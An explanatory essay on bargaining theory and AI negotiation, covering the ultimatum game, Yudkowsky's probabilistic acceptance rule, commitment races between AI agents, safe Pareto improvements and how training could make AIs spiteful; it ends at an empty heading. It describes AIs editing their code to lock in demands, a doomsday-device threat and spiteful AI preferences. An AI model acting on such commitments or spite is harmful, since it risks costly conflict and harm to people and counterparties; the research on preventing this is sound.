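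People also seem to be most stubborn about demands they can defend as fair. In an experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, two players divided the chances of winning a prize worth three times as much to one of them. Agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75 percent chance for the player with the smaller prize, which equalized their expected winnings. When both prizes were worth the same, players always split the chances equally. An agent should therefore take a stubborn demand for half more seriously than an equally stubborn demand for 90 percent, which an opponent would have trouble defending as fair.

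### When best-responding is stable

A proposer can safely make whichever offer earns him the most, given the refusals he predicts, if the lowest offer each responder will accept is fixed and hidden from him, and neither side's behaviour affects later bargains. A buyer who makes one final offer to an anonymous seller is close to this case. His offer won't change her existing attitude to low offers. If $5 is the offer that earns him the most, offering less to avoid accommodating her would only cost him money.

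When a proposer can see how responders behaved before, his best strategy can reward those who refused a low offer with a higher one. With Calvillo and Burgeno's students, offering $3 to those who had accepted it before and $5 to the rest would earn him about $5.70 on average, compared with $4.80 without that history. The information is worth 90 cents per deal, as long as people answered the earlier offer honestly.

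If everyone who would accept $3 learns to refuse it in public, he will offer everyone $5 and average $4.80 again. By then, each refusal of a $3 offer that the responder would otherwise have accepted will have destroyed $10. If responders actually become harder to please, he will be worse off than if nobody had kept records.

An agent that bargains with thousands of people can reward stubbornness even if it meets each of them only once. Customers can tell each other that holding out works, so someone who has never dealt with the agent can arrive with a threshold she learned from others. Companies that design bargaining software can also adjust its demands after watching how the agent responds. The agent can limit the incentive to hold out by capping its offers, ignoring records that opponents could have staged, or following a rule that makes excessive demands unprofitable. With each of these,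 it will sometimes lose a deal that a best response would have saved.

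## Accepting unfair offers with a set probability

Yudkowsky proposes a rule that makes excessive demands unprofitable without always refusing them. The responder decides what split would be fair, say $5 each, and always accepts that much or more. She accepts lower offers with a probability that leaves the proposer with slightly less on average than he would get from a fair split. He then has no reason to offer less, but if he does, they still usually reach a deal.

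### The rule for $10

If the responder accepts an offer of q dollars with probability p, the proposer averages p × (10 − q). For this to equal the $5 he would keep from a fair split, p has to be 5/(10 − q), or 5/6 for an offer of $4. At exactly that probability, he would earn the same from every offer up to $5, so Yudkowsky makes refusals slightly more likely:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
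|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Under this rule, low offers reduce the responder's expected payoff far more than the proposer's. Yudkowsky accepts this because the rule only has to ensure that the proposer gains nothing by offering less.

She could give him the same incentive by refusing everything under $5. But if he offered $4.99 because he thought it was fair, they would both get nothing. Under the probabilistic rule, she accepts $4.99 about 99.8 percent of the time.

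A proposer can use the same method against a responder who refuses anything under $9. If he thinks $5 is fair, he offers $9 with a probability just under 5/9, about 55 percent, and otherwise makes an offer she will refuse. She averages about $4.95 and he averages 55 cents. He would earn $1 by always offering $9, but then she would get more by demanding $9 than by accepting $5.

His offer the rest of the time matters if she may be bluffing. If he offers $5 then and she takes it, she averages about $7.20. In Yudkowsky's example, the proposer offers $9 half the time and $1 the other half. A responder who refuses the dollar averages $4.50, and a bluffer who takes it averages $5.

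### Agents that predict each other

Yudkowsky designed the rule for agents that can predict each other, for example by reading each other's code. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, so a responder offered $1 should take it. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. The responder should still take the $1, because she has already seen the offer.

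Under logical decision theory, the responder chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is used, including in the proposer's prediction of her. Her policy towards $1 offers therefore affects what he offers. In "updateless" versions of the theory, she still counts this effect after seeing the offer.

A responder who follows logical decision theory can get $9 from a proposer who follows causal decision theory by refusing anything less. He works out how she would answer every offer, so he offers $9. If the roles are reversed, the logical proposer offers $1 and the causal responder takes it. When both follow logical decision theory, each would like to settle on an extreme demand first, and neither has an obvious advantage. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a solution to this case from the theory, and he offers the probabilistic rule as an informal suggestion.

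### From unequal bargains to threats

Yudkowsky described an earlier version without randomness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose Alice and Bob get 8 points each if they fail to cooperate, and Alice thinks a fair deal would give them 12 each. She should refuse a deal that gives her 9 and Bob 14, since otherwise people who can predict her will never offer anything better. But if Bob honestly believes that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair, she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for him. Both get more than 8, but Bob gets less than 12, so he gains nothing by disagreeing with her about what is fair.

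In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other thinks that player deserves. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both. However, Bob's idea of fairness would then affect only Alice's payoff, so he could hurt her without losing anything himself. Another commenter used the name "pirates" for agents who, when two outcomes are equally good for them, pick the one that is worse for the other side. With an exponent of 1, a pirate would average $5 whatever he offered, so he would offer $1. The exponent of 1.01 adds a tiny penalty, which is enough to deter him.

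But the exponent deters unfair offers only when the proposer's spite is very weak. A proposer who would pay more than about half a cent to take a dollar from the responder prefers some unfair offer to an equal split. If he counts each dollar she gets as a 30-cent loss to himself, a fair offer is his best choice only if she accepts an offer of $4 with a probability below 73 percent and an offer of $1 with a probability below 40 percent.

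*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the 2013 idea. Each player has a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, and the players choose the best outcome in both sets. In one example, full cooperation would give each player 1 point, but each thinks they should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, they insist that the other get slightly less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each, almost a quarter less than they could have had, because their ideas of fairness are incompatible.

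Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applies the probabilistic rule to threats in general. The rule also works for Ganzfried's two drivers at a single-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, each loses 10. If taking turns is fair, each should average zero, so a driver who meets someone committed to going straight can swerve just under 10/11 of the time. If she swerves 90 percent of the time, the committed driver averages −0.1, which is worse than he would do by taking turns. She averages −1.9, compared with −10 if she never swerved.

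### Why people may refuse more often

Calvillo and Burgeno's students, who saw 20 offers each, were much harsher than the rule on offers of $3 or less.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by students | Proposer's average under the rule | Proposer's average against students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.99 | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $4.98 | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $4.98 | $2.16 |
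| $1 | 55% | 20% | $4.97 | $1.80 |

Yudkowsky notices that a proposer earns roughly what he tried to give the responder, with extra leniency around $4. But the gap between people's acceptance rates and the rule's depends on the experiment. Students who saw only a single $2 offer accepted it 54 percent of the time, not far below the rule's 62 percent.

Yudkowsky suggests that harsher refusals could make sense in a population that includes "doves", who accept low offers too readily. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70 percent, so a proposer who offers it earns $4.90 on average. Doves accept it 90 percent of the time, which earns him $6.30 on average. If a fraction d of responders are doves and he can't recognise them, offering $3 to everyone earns him an average of 4.90 + 1.40d dollars. When d is above 1/14, this exceeds the $5 he would get from an even split, so the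 low offer is again more profitable.

The 1.01 rule is even more fragile, because it makes a $3 offer only 2 cents worse than a fair one. One dove in about 78 responders is enough to make $3 the better offer. If the other responders accepted $3 only 45 percent of the time, as the students did, it would take a population of about 59 percent doves. A responder who thinks doves are common therefore has a reason to refuse more often than the rule requires. This doesn't show that people refuse low offers because they think doves are common, since inequity aversion and spite also make acceptance fall steeply as offers get lower.

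### Designed and natural stubbornness

Yudkowsky's rule does not apply to a farmer whose field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The farmer should not reject the harvest, because the yield does not depend on how farmers respond to it. A robot that refuses anything under $9 may be just as inflexible as the field, but somebody may have built it that way because they expected proposers to give in. Yudkowsky advises offering $9 to a robot designed this way at most 55 percent of the time. If proposers always gave in to simple machines, any agent that could rewrite its own code would have a reason to become one.

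The same distinction applies to the used car if the buyer's bank won't lend him more than $5,300. If that is the bank's own policy, the seller should take the $300 gain, assuming she has no better buyer. If he asked the bank to set the limit so that he could show it to her, she should accept just under 5/9 of the time, as she would with an offer of $1 out of $10. Companies create the second kind of limit when they choose to have customers deal with staff who really can't change the terms.

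Samin largely agrees with Yudkowsky, although his advice sounds stricter. He recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, and ignoring whether its behaviour could have depended on the response. A commenter objected that a driver swerves if a boulder rolls towards her car, so agents would have an incentive to pass themselves off as boulders. Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. In his view, agents that follow logical decision theory do swerve for natural boulders, but not for ones that somebody created to influence them. The practical difficulty is telling whether an opponent's stubbornness was created for that purpose.

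A proposer who can't tell whether a responder would have demanded $9 anyway can compare the costs of the two mistakes. If he gives in 55 percent of the time instead of always, he loses an average of 45 cents on each responder who would have. If he always gives in, he loses $4 on each responder who would have settled for $5 but learns to demand $9. The 55 percent policy is better if always giving in would create more than about one new $9 responder for every nine who already exist. Giving in creates none in a single anonymous bargain, but an agent with thousands of customers could easily exceed that ratio.

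*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a natural rock to argue that no decision theory is best in every situation. Two players each name an amount, and each gets that amount if the total is at most $10. One "player" is a rock with $9 painted on it. An agent that always gives in gets $1, while the rock gets $9, which is more than the agent could average against a copy of itself. An agent that sometimes holds out averages less than $1 against the rock, so it does worse than a player who always asks for $1. One reply is that nobody can choose to be a natural rock. If a designer builds a $9 rock to profit from agents that follow the probabilistic rule, the rock will average slightly less than $5.

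### Disagreement about what is fair

The formula works equally well for an unfair target. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that a responder can make the proposer's best choice any offer short of the whole sum. For example, she could always accept $8 and accept any lower offer of $q with a probability just under 2/(10 − q). She would then accept an offer of $5 just under 40 percent of the time, and a self-interested proposer who foresaw this would offer $8.

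*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) asks why refusing offers below $5 isn't a threat, since refusal costs the responder money and helps her only if the proposer gives in. Several replies say the difference is fairness, because a responder who insists on $5 wants only an equal share, unlike one who insists on $9. But payoffs alone can't settle what is fair. One commenter imagines two people dividing apples, one of whom claims a larger share because he is hungrier, while the other argues that the hungrier person should get less because he is heavier.

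Yudkowsky answers that once most agents see $5 as fair, nobody gains by claiming to deserve more, because the others will apply the rule. But an equal split is less obviously fair when the players have paid for their roles. In Güth and Tietz's experiment, which auctioned the roles, responders typically got about a third of the money. A responder who still thought half was fair would refuse an offer of a third about one time in four.

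She could revise her idea of fairness after many refusals, but then a stubborn population could train her to accept less. Samin would not revise it, especially not towards an unequal split. A commenter worries that in complicated bargains, where ideas of fairness differ more, this could waste almost as much as never giving in.

### Unknown payoffs

To use the rule, the responder has to know what the proposer gains from a deal and what he gets without one. Suppose he can get $3 elsewhere if she refuses, but she doesn't know this and uses the $10 formula. An equal split still earns him $5. If he offers $1, he averages $4.97 from the deals she accepts and $1.34 from his outside option when she refuses, for a total of $6.31, so he now does best with the lowest offer.

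If she knows about the $3, she can correct for it. The deal creates only $7 of gains, or $3.50 each, so a fair split gives him $6.50 and her $3.50. If he offers her q dollars, where q is less than 3.5, she should accept with a probability just under 3.5/(7 − q), or about 58 percent for a $1 offer. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that the calculation has to include the other side's costs and opportunities. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs not to give in at all, which protects her incentives but gives up the rule's main advantage over a fixed threshold.

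### When nobody foresees the policy

The responder's policy is useful only if some proposers foresee it and respond to it.

The rule can earn a responder more than accepting everything would, even if few proposers foresee her policy. Suppose a fraction f of proposers foresee it and make the offer that earns them the most, while the rest offer $1. If she accepts everything, she gets $1 from all of them. If she follows the rule, she gets $5 from those who foresee it and an average of 55 cents from the others, so she does better when f is above 10 percent. If the others offer $4 instead, f must be above about 14 percent. If she refused everything below $5, f would have to be above 20 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

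Publishing a policy is one way to make it foreseeable. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating. The chance was 100 percent for the best rating, 90 percent for an average one, 70 percent for below average and 50 percent for being put on an improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The employee worked in financial risk analysis, and a commenter warned that colleagues in most other jobs would see this as a nasty trick.

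Publishing doesn't help if the proposer has already fixed his offer. Samin replies that the responder should use the same probabilities whoever decided first, so that the proposer gains nothing by committing early. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), doubts that this solves the problem. The responder refuses to adjust her policy to the proposer's because adjusting would make her exploitable, and he may refuse to adjust to hers for the same reason. DiGiovanni argues that the rule prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if the other side best-responds to it, and sees little reason to expect either. If both sides try to commit first, they can end up with incompatible demands.

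### Lost deals and second offers

Even when the rule works as intended, it wastes money whenever somebody makes an unfair offer. With a $4 offer, 17 percent of deals fail and the two players together lose $1.68 on average. With a $1 offer, they lose $4.48. Yudkowsky accepts some waste because Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid it and give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. If both sides agree on what is fair and expect the rule to be used, all their deals go through.

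A proposer can also exploit the random rule if he can make a second offer. He could open with $1, which the responder accepts 55 percent of the time, and offer $5 if she refuses. He would average about $7.20. To prevent this, she has to either refuse even a fair second offer, or refuse every opening offer and use the random rule only for the last one. Samin suggests doing the latter and explaining the policy to the other side. But a proposer may have an honest reason to improve his offer, such as another buyer dropping out. A commenter who raised this case could not find a rule that allowed for it without becoming exploitable.

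### Refusing money already on the table

A causal decision theorist would say the responder makes a mistake if she refuses an offer of $4. Once the proposer has made the offer, she can take it or get nothing, and nothing she does now will change his prediction. Under logical decision theory, she should still refuse some of the time, because she is choosing the policy that he predicted.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz identifies a gap in this reasoning. Functional decision theory, a version developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires an agent to consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. They do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes in such an impossible case. Without a method for this, nobody can derive the 83 percent acceptance rate for a $4 offer from the theory.

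The rule doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument. DiGiovanni points out that an agent following causal decision theory can commit to a policy in advance if it expects others to predict that policy. A developer who programs a bargaining agent makes such a commitment before any offer arrives. If enough proposers will foresee the program's behaviour, causal decision theory also recommends building in the refusals, provided that the agent can't override them once it receives an offer.

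## Commitments and spite between AI agents

Human bargainers have to infer each other's policies from reputation or temper. AI agents might instead show each other their code, or prove that they have committed to a policy. Each could then base its demand on how the other's program would respond.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and then makes a move. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites an early example by Preston McAfee for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. McAfee's program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and betrays every other program. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching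 to another program.

Bargaining is harder because the two sides want different agreements. In an example by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times. The first option is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each assistant submits a program to bargain for it, and the programs can read each other. Each assistant thinks the other will probably submit a program that asks for its own favourite time but gives way to any program that never budges. The best response to that is a program that never budges. If both assistants reason this way, both submit such a program, and the meeting never happens even though the programs can read each other.

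Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether language models can predict what such code will do. The researchers collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the programs when their revealing names were hidden, and for 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that use randomness, which any program following Yudkowsky's set-probability rule would need to do.

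The researchers also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Copies told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents. Neither experiment involved dividing a sum of money, so agents that can read strategic code may still fail to make compatible demands.

### DiGiovanni's two phases

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who interact in two phases. In the first phase, each can make binding commitments, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, and spend time thinking or building new abilities. Commitments can be partial, so Alice might commit to never accepting less than half and decide the rest of her program later. This phase ends once each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

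In the second phase, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if there is no deal, such as walking away or fighting. They either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible ones and do what they said they would.

As a simplified example, DiGiovanni gives Alice a conditional program for bargaining with Bob. With $10 to divide, she demands all of it when she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them. Otherwise she accepts no less than $5, and fights if they disagree.

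| Bob's program | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts any split | Alice gets $10 |
| Demands $5 and never gives way | $5 each |
| Demands $6 and never gives way | They fight |
| Is a copy of Alice's | $5 each or a fight |

When Bob's program is a copy of Alice's, her program searches for a proof that his would let her have all $10. No valid proof exists, because his program either demands everything or requires at least $5. Bob's program fails for the same reason. Both programs then default to accepting no less than $5, and only an even split satisfies both.

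However, the description doesn't guarantee that they reach it. It gives the least each program will accept but not what each will ask for. If both ask for $5, they agree. If both open at $7 and have no rule for lowering their demands, they fight over the $10, even though each would have accepted $5. The search for a proof also needs a time limit, because a program that kept searching when facing a copy of itself would never make a demand.

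### The race to commit

Schelling saw that a bargainer who commits first can leave the other with only a small share. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will therefore want to commit as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully about what to commit to. Who counts as first depends on what each bargainer knows when committing, not on clock time. Bob can commit a year after Alice and still hold out for $9 if he hasn't yet learned what she did.

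A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, describes how this can go wrong. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of the $10. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so they find out only after their demands add up to $12.

Two AIs can clash even if both only want to protect themselves from bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. In the $10 game, both solutions give each side $5. But if Alice has no use for more than $6, the Nash solution is still $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her $3.75 and Bob $6.25,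 which is 62.5 percent of each side's maximum. If Alice insists on the Nash split and Bob on the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, each will see the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

One objection is that an advanced AI would see this outcome coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to stop thinking early, so an AI may bind itself before it is wise enough to do so well. Another objection is that people rarely fight this way. He answers that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, that others could verify that commitment more easily than a human promise, and that reputation may restrain an AI less. His argument rests on reasoning and examples, and he says he is not certain the problem is big.

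### Choosing not to know

Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why Bob might not. Alice's program might be able to detect whether he looked. If he did, he probably wanted to adjust to her demand and is therefore more likely to give in, which gives her a reason to demand more.

Suppose she demands $8 from him in that case, so that looking guarantees him $2. If he commits to $5 without looking, he gets $5 if her demand is compatible with his and nothing if it isn't. Not looking earns him more on average if the chance of compatible demands is above 40 percent. At 50 percent, he averages $2.50 instead of $2, but half of all deals fail, which costs the two of them a combined average of $5. If a failed deal also leads to a fight that costs each side $3, not looking earns him more only if the chance of compatible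 demands is above 62.5 percent.

An agent can also defend itself by staying ignorant. Suppose Alice plans to adopt a careful program but can't yet prove that she has. In the meantime, Bob may try to commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if his commitment will influence her. She can show him that it won't by blocking incoming information until her program is ready. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, because Bob may also block incoming information and commit to a demand that she can't see.

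Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a simple version of this with people. One player demanded a share, and the other could commit in advance to making her own demand without seeing his. If she sees that he has asked for $9 out of $10, she does best to ask for $1. If he knows she won't see his demand, he can't use it to make her ask for less and has to guess what she will ask for. Subjects learned to choose not to see the demand, but only after a long time. The result doesn't show how often AI agents would discover or use this strategy.

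Bob might try to get both benefits by submitting a program that opens with a high demand and lowers it only if the two demands clash. But Alice can read that clause, and her best response is to demand more from a program that backs down. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about an AI that demands 60 percent unless it finds an incompatible commitment. The AI may fear that this exception encourages such commitments, and so make its demand unconditional.

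### Why DiGiovanni doesn't assume equilibrium

Bargaining theory usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, where each side best-responds to the other's actual program. This requires the agents to have accurate beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni argues that they may have a reason to avoid forming such beliefs, since an agent that learns too much about the other before committing can end up with a worse deal.

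Agents could also learn from each other's past behaviour, but DiGiovanni argues that earlier bargains may have had much lower stakes and that each agent's beliefs about others will have changed since then. An agent also cannot rely on asking what it would do in the other's place, because there may be several reasonable ways to approach the problem, and its answer may predict only agents that share its approach. Even two agents that follow the same decision theory may model the bargain differently.

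DiGiovanni would therefore start from what each agent believes about the other and work out which program looks best to that agent. In the meeting example, each assistant's choice is a best response to what it expects, and they still get nothing. Even so, he writes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, though he objects to arguments that treat this as guaranteed.

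His model is also highly simplified, with only two agents, fully credible commitments, and no private information about payoffs. It doesn't explicitly include reputations or the choices of human developers. Uncertainty about a rival's outside option, which matters in almost every real sale, would be a further reason for deals to fail.

### Limiting the damage of a clash

If agents can't be sure of making compatible demands, they may still be able to reduce the harm when their demands conflict. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how all the agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

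One way to do this is to wrap each side's original program in a renegotiation program, which first predicts the outcome of running both originals. If that outcome is wasteful and both sides have named the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they act as they originally would have. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands 50 percent, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still clash, but they compete for control without the device.

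A lottery could replace the fight. Suppose Bob would win a fight over the $10 six times in ten, and fighting would cost each side $3. On average, the fight is worth $3 to him and $1 to Alice. A lottery with the same odds is worth $6 to him and $4 to her. However, Alice might propose an even lottery, which is worth $5 to each and is also better for both than fighting. If each insists on a different lottery, they face the original problem again.

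DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash, and a rule chosen in advance picks one from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each assistant, so they would meet at the third time instead of not at all.

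The guarantee is much weaker in the $10 game. Giving Bob the full $10 is efficient and leaves Alice with nothing, so her guaranteed minimum is zero, and by the same reasoning so is his. Both already get zero when an offer is refused in the ordinary ultimatum game, so the guarantee helps only if a clash would leave them with less than that, for example by destroying the $10 and costing each side another $3. They could still agree on something better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

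The proof assumes that neither side expects the other to bargain harder against a program because that program is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and his colleagues argue that if Alice offers to renegotiate only with opponents who don't raise their demands in response, Bob loses the offer by raising his. But if Bob notices only that Alice is willing to renegotiate, and not her condition, he may treat that as a sign of weakness. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges that the paper's algorithm offers to renegotiate too freely and needs a condition of this kind.

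A safer fallback can also tempt agents to demand more. Suppose a demand of $5 succeeds 80 percent of the time, a demand of $7 succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a clash costs $3. The lower demand earns $3.40 on average and the higher one $3.00. If renegotiation reduces the cost of a clash to zero, the lower demand earns $4.00 and the higher one $4.20, so the agent now asks for $7 and clashes twice as often. To prevent this, an opponent might agree to renegotiate only with agents whose demands are the same as they would have been without renegotiation. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled exactly how to define that condition or how to verify it.

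All these results are theoretical. The Center plans to test whether current models make commitments that rule out such improvements. It reports anecdotally that models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

### Spite as an AI's own preference

These agents clash although neither wants to harm the other. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers AIs that do want to harm others. It calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. This definition includes a general wish to harm others, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness, where an agent values harming those it thinks have wronged it.

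Spite makes fighting less costly to the agent, because it values the other side's losses. Suppose Alice and Bob can fight over the $10 with equal chances of winning, at a cost of $3 each, so that each expects $2. A selfish agent accepts any settlement worth at least $2. An agent that loses t for each dollar the other gets values the fight at 2 − 2t and a settlement of x dollars at x − t(10 − x). It accepts if

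x ≥ (2 + 8t) / (1 + t).

| Value of t for both agents | Least each will accept | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | From $2–$8 to $8–$2 |
| 0.5 | $4.00 | From $4–$6 to $6–$4 |
| 1 | $5.00 | Only $5–$5 |
| 1.5 | $5.60 | None |

Moderately spiteful agents can still reach a deal, but fewer of their possible demands are compatible. When the spite parameter t is above 1 for both agents, they fight even if each knows exactly what the other wants, and they lose $6 fighting over $10.

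### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways training might select for spite. Spite could work as a commitment device, like the temper in Robert Frank's argument, if other agents concede more to an AI they believe would enjoy hurting them. It could also be an easy way to score well. If developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead of its rivals, harming a rival helps an agent as much as gaining does. An agent rewarded for its own money minus its opponent's has a t of exactly 1, so it would refuse any offer below $5 of the $10.

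An AI could also learn spite from people. If its training data contain people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, a preference for retaliation may be the simplest way to match their behaviour. Finally, training may produce a useful habit that goes too far in new situations. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment never happens, and training never corrects its harshness.

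The proposed remedies follow from these causes. Developers could select agents on their absolute scores instead of their rank, and give them some reward for benefiting others. They could search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. They could replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, leave out games that reward looking reckless, and filter vindictive examples out of human data.

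Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will usually try to preserve what it wants, so an early change might last, though they are not confident that it would. If an AI's final goals develop from habits it forms early in training, developers have to predict which habits will survive. If the early history makes little difference, developers have to rely on the training objective, and the AI may still learn something different from what they intended. The paper reports no experiments on whether training produces spite in these ways or whether the remedies reduce it.

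### Would a less spiteful AI get worse offers?

Removing an AI's spite could backfire, because other agents may offer it less if they no longer expect it to refuse. The smallest whole-dollar offer that a responder with a t of 0.5 accepts is $4, but without spite she accepts $1. If every proposer knows this, removing her spite costs her $3 a game.

Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already fixed their policies. Suppose a fraction f of proposers know the lowest offer she will accept, which is $4 with spite and $1 without it, and offer exactly that. The rest offer everyone $3. With spite, she refuses the $3 offers and averages 4f dollars. Without it, she accepts every offer and averages f + 3(1 − f) dollars, so spite earns her more only if f is above one half. If the uninformed proposers offer $5 instead, she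 accepts every offer even with spite, so she loses money by giving it up if even a few proposers can see the change.

This argument is therefore strongest when preferences are hidden, and weaker for AIs that can inspect each other's programs. Some proposed ways to limit conflict depend on one AI being able to verify a change in another's goals. An AI can't count on rivals seeing its cooperative commitments but not noticing that it has become less spiteful.

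They also argue that reducing spite matters most if developers have failed to give the AI the goals they intended. If such an AI gets a worse deal, the people whose goals it doesn't share don't lose anything. This argument doesn't apply to someone whose agent sells their car for a lower price.

### Deterrence without spite

That seller doesn't need a spiteful agent, because her agent can refuse low offers by policy. Macé and colleagues want AIs to be able to punish bad behaviour to deter it, but not because the AIs value the harm. An agent that refuses anything below $4 can get the same offers as the responder with a t of 0.5, if proposers can verify its policy. It has no reason to hurt them when doing so wouldn't change anyone's offers.

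A limited policy, such as Yudkowsky's rule, also specifies how much punishment is enough, whereas a vengeful agent might go on punishing after the proposer has raised his offer. People may be poor models for this restraint. Jackson and others, in a review of research on revenge cited by Macé and colleagues, report that people choosing a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another.

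An observer can't always tell from a refusal whether an agent is acting out of spite or keeping a commitment meant to deter low offers. Someone who refuses $2 in a game that nobody else will see looks vengeful, but an AI may do the same because the proposer had read its program before making the offer. A better test is to set both sides' money by a random draw and see whether the agent that is ahead will pay to destroy the other's money. If nobody can predict or learn of its choice, deterrence can't explain the payment. Macé and colleagues call for tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment, and regard the lack of a clear standard as one of the main obstacles to their proposals.

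## How language models play the ultimatum game

Researchers have also tested how language models play the ultimatum game without giving them a bargaining policy. Some models offer people almost nothing, with the stated reason that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. Others give away most of the money to avoid a refusal.

### Six models and four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Mistral 7B, and two Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In half of the prompts, the model had its own money to split, and in the other half it advised a person who did. The other player was described as either a person or another AI, and the stakes were $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, though both the player and the money were imaginary. Araujo and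 Uhlig asked each model each question at least 50 times, each time in a new conversation. They also asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.23% |
| Gemma 3 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Large Llama | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Small Llama | 67.9% | 36.3% |

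Human proposers offer about 40 percent on average. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook solution in both roles, and the minimum it accepts averages about 2 cents out of $10. Every model offers more on average than the minimum it accepts. The gap is widest for the large Llama, which offers 44 percent but would accept 10 percent.

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it proposes roughly equal splits and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away much more than half. The same model can switch between these patterns when the prompt changes. With $10 at stake, the large Llama offers another AI about 92 percent when it plays for itself, but about 20 percent when it advises a person.

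A model has no obvious use for $10, so its generosity with hypothetical money of its own may not show how it would bargain for a client. Its responses to the prompts in which it advises a person are better evidence of that.

Most of the models also offer more when the responder is human. DeepSeek raises its offer by an average of 27 percentage points, while Gemma lowers its offer by 24. Each tenfold increase in the stake lowers four models' average offers by 5 to 13 points, raises Gemma's by 6, and hardly changes GPT-5 mini's. Offering a smaller share of a larger sum can be sensible, since people refuse low offers less often when more money is at stake.

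### Advice for a person with $10

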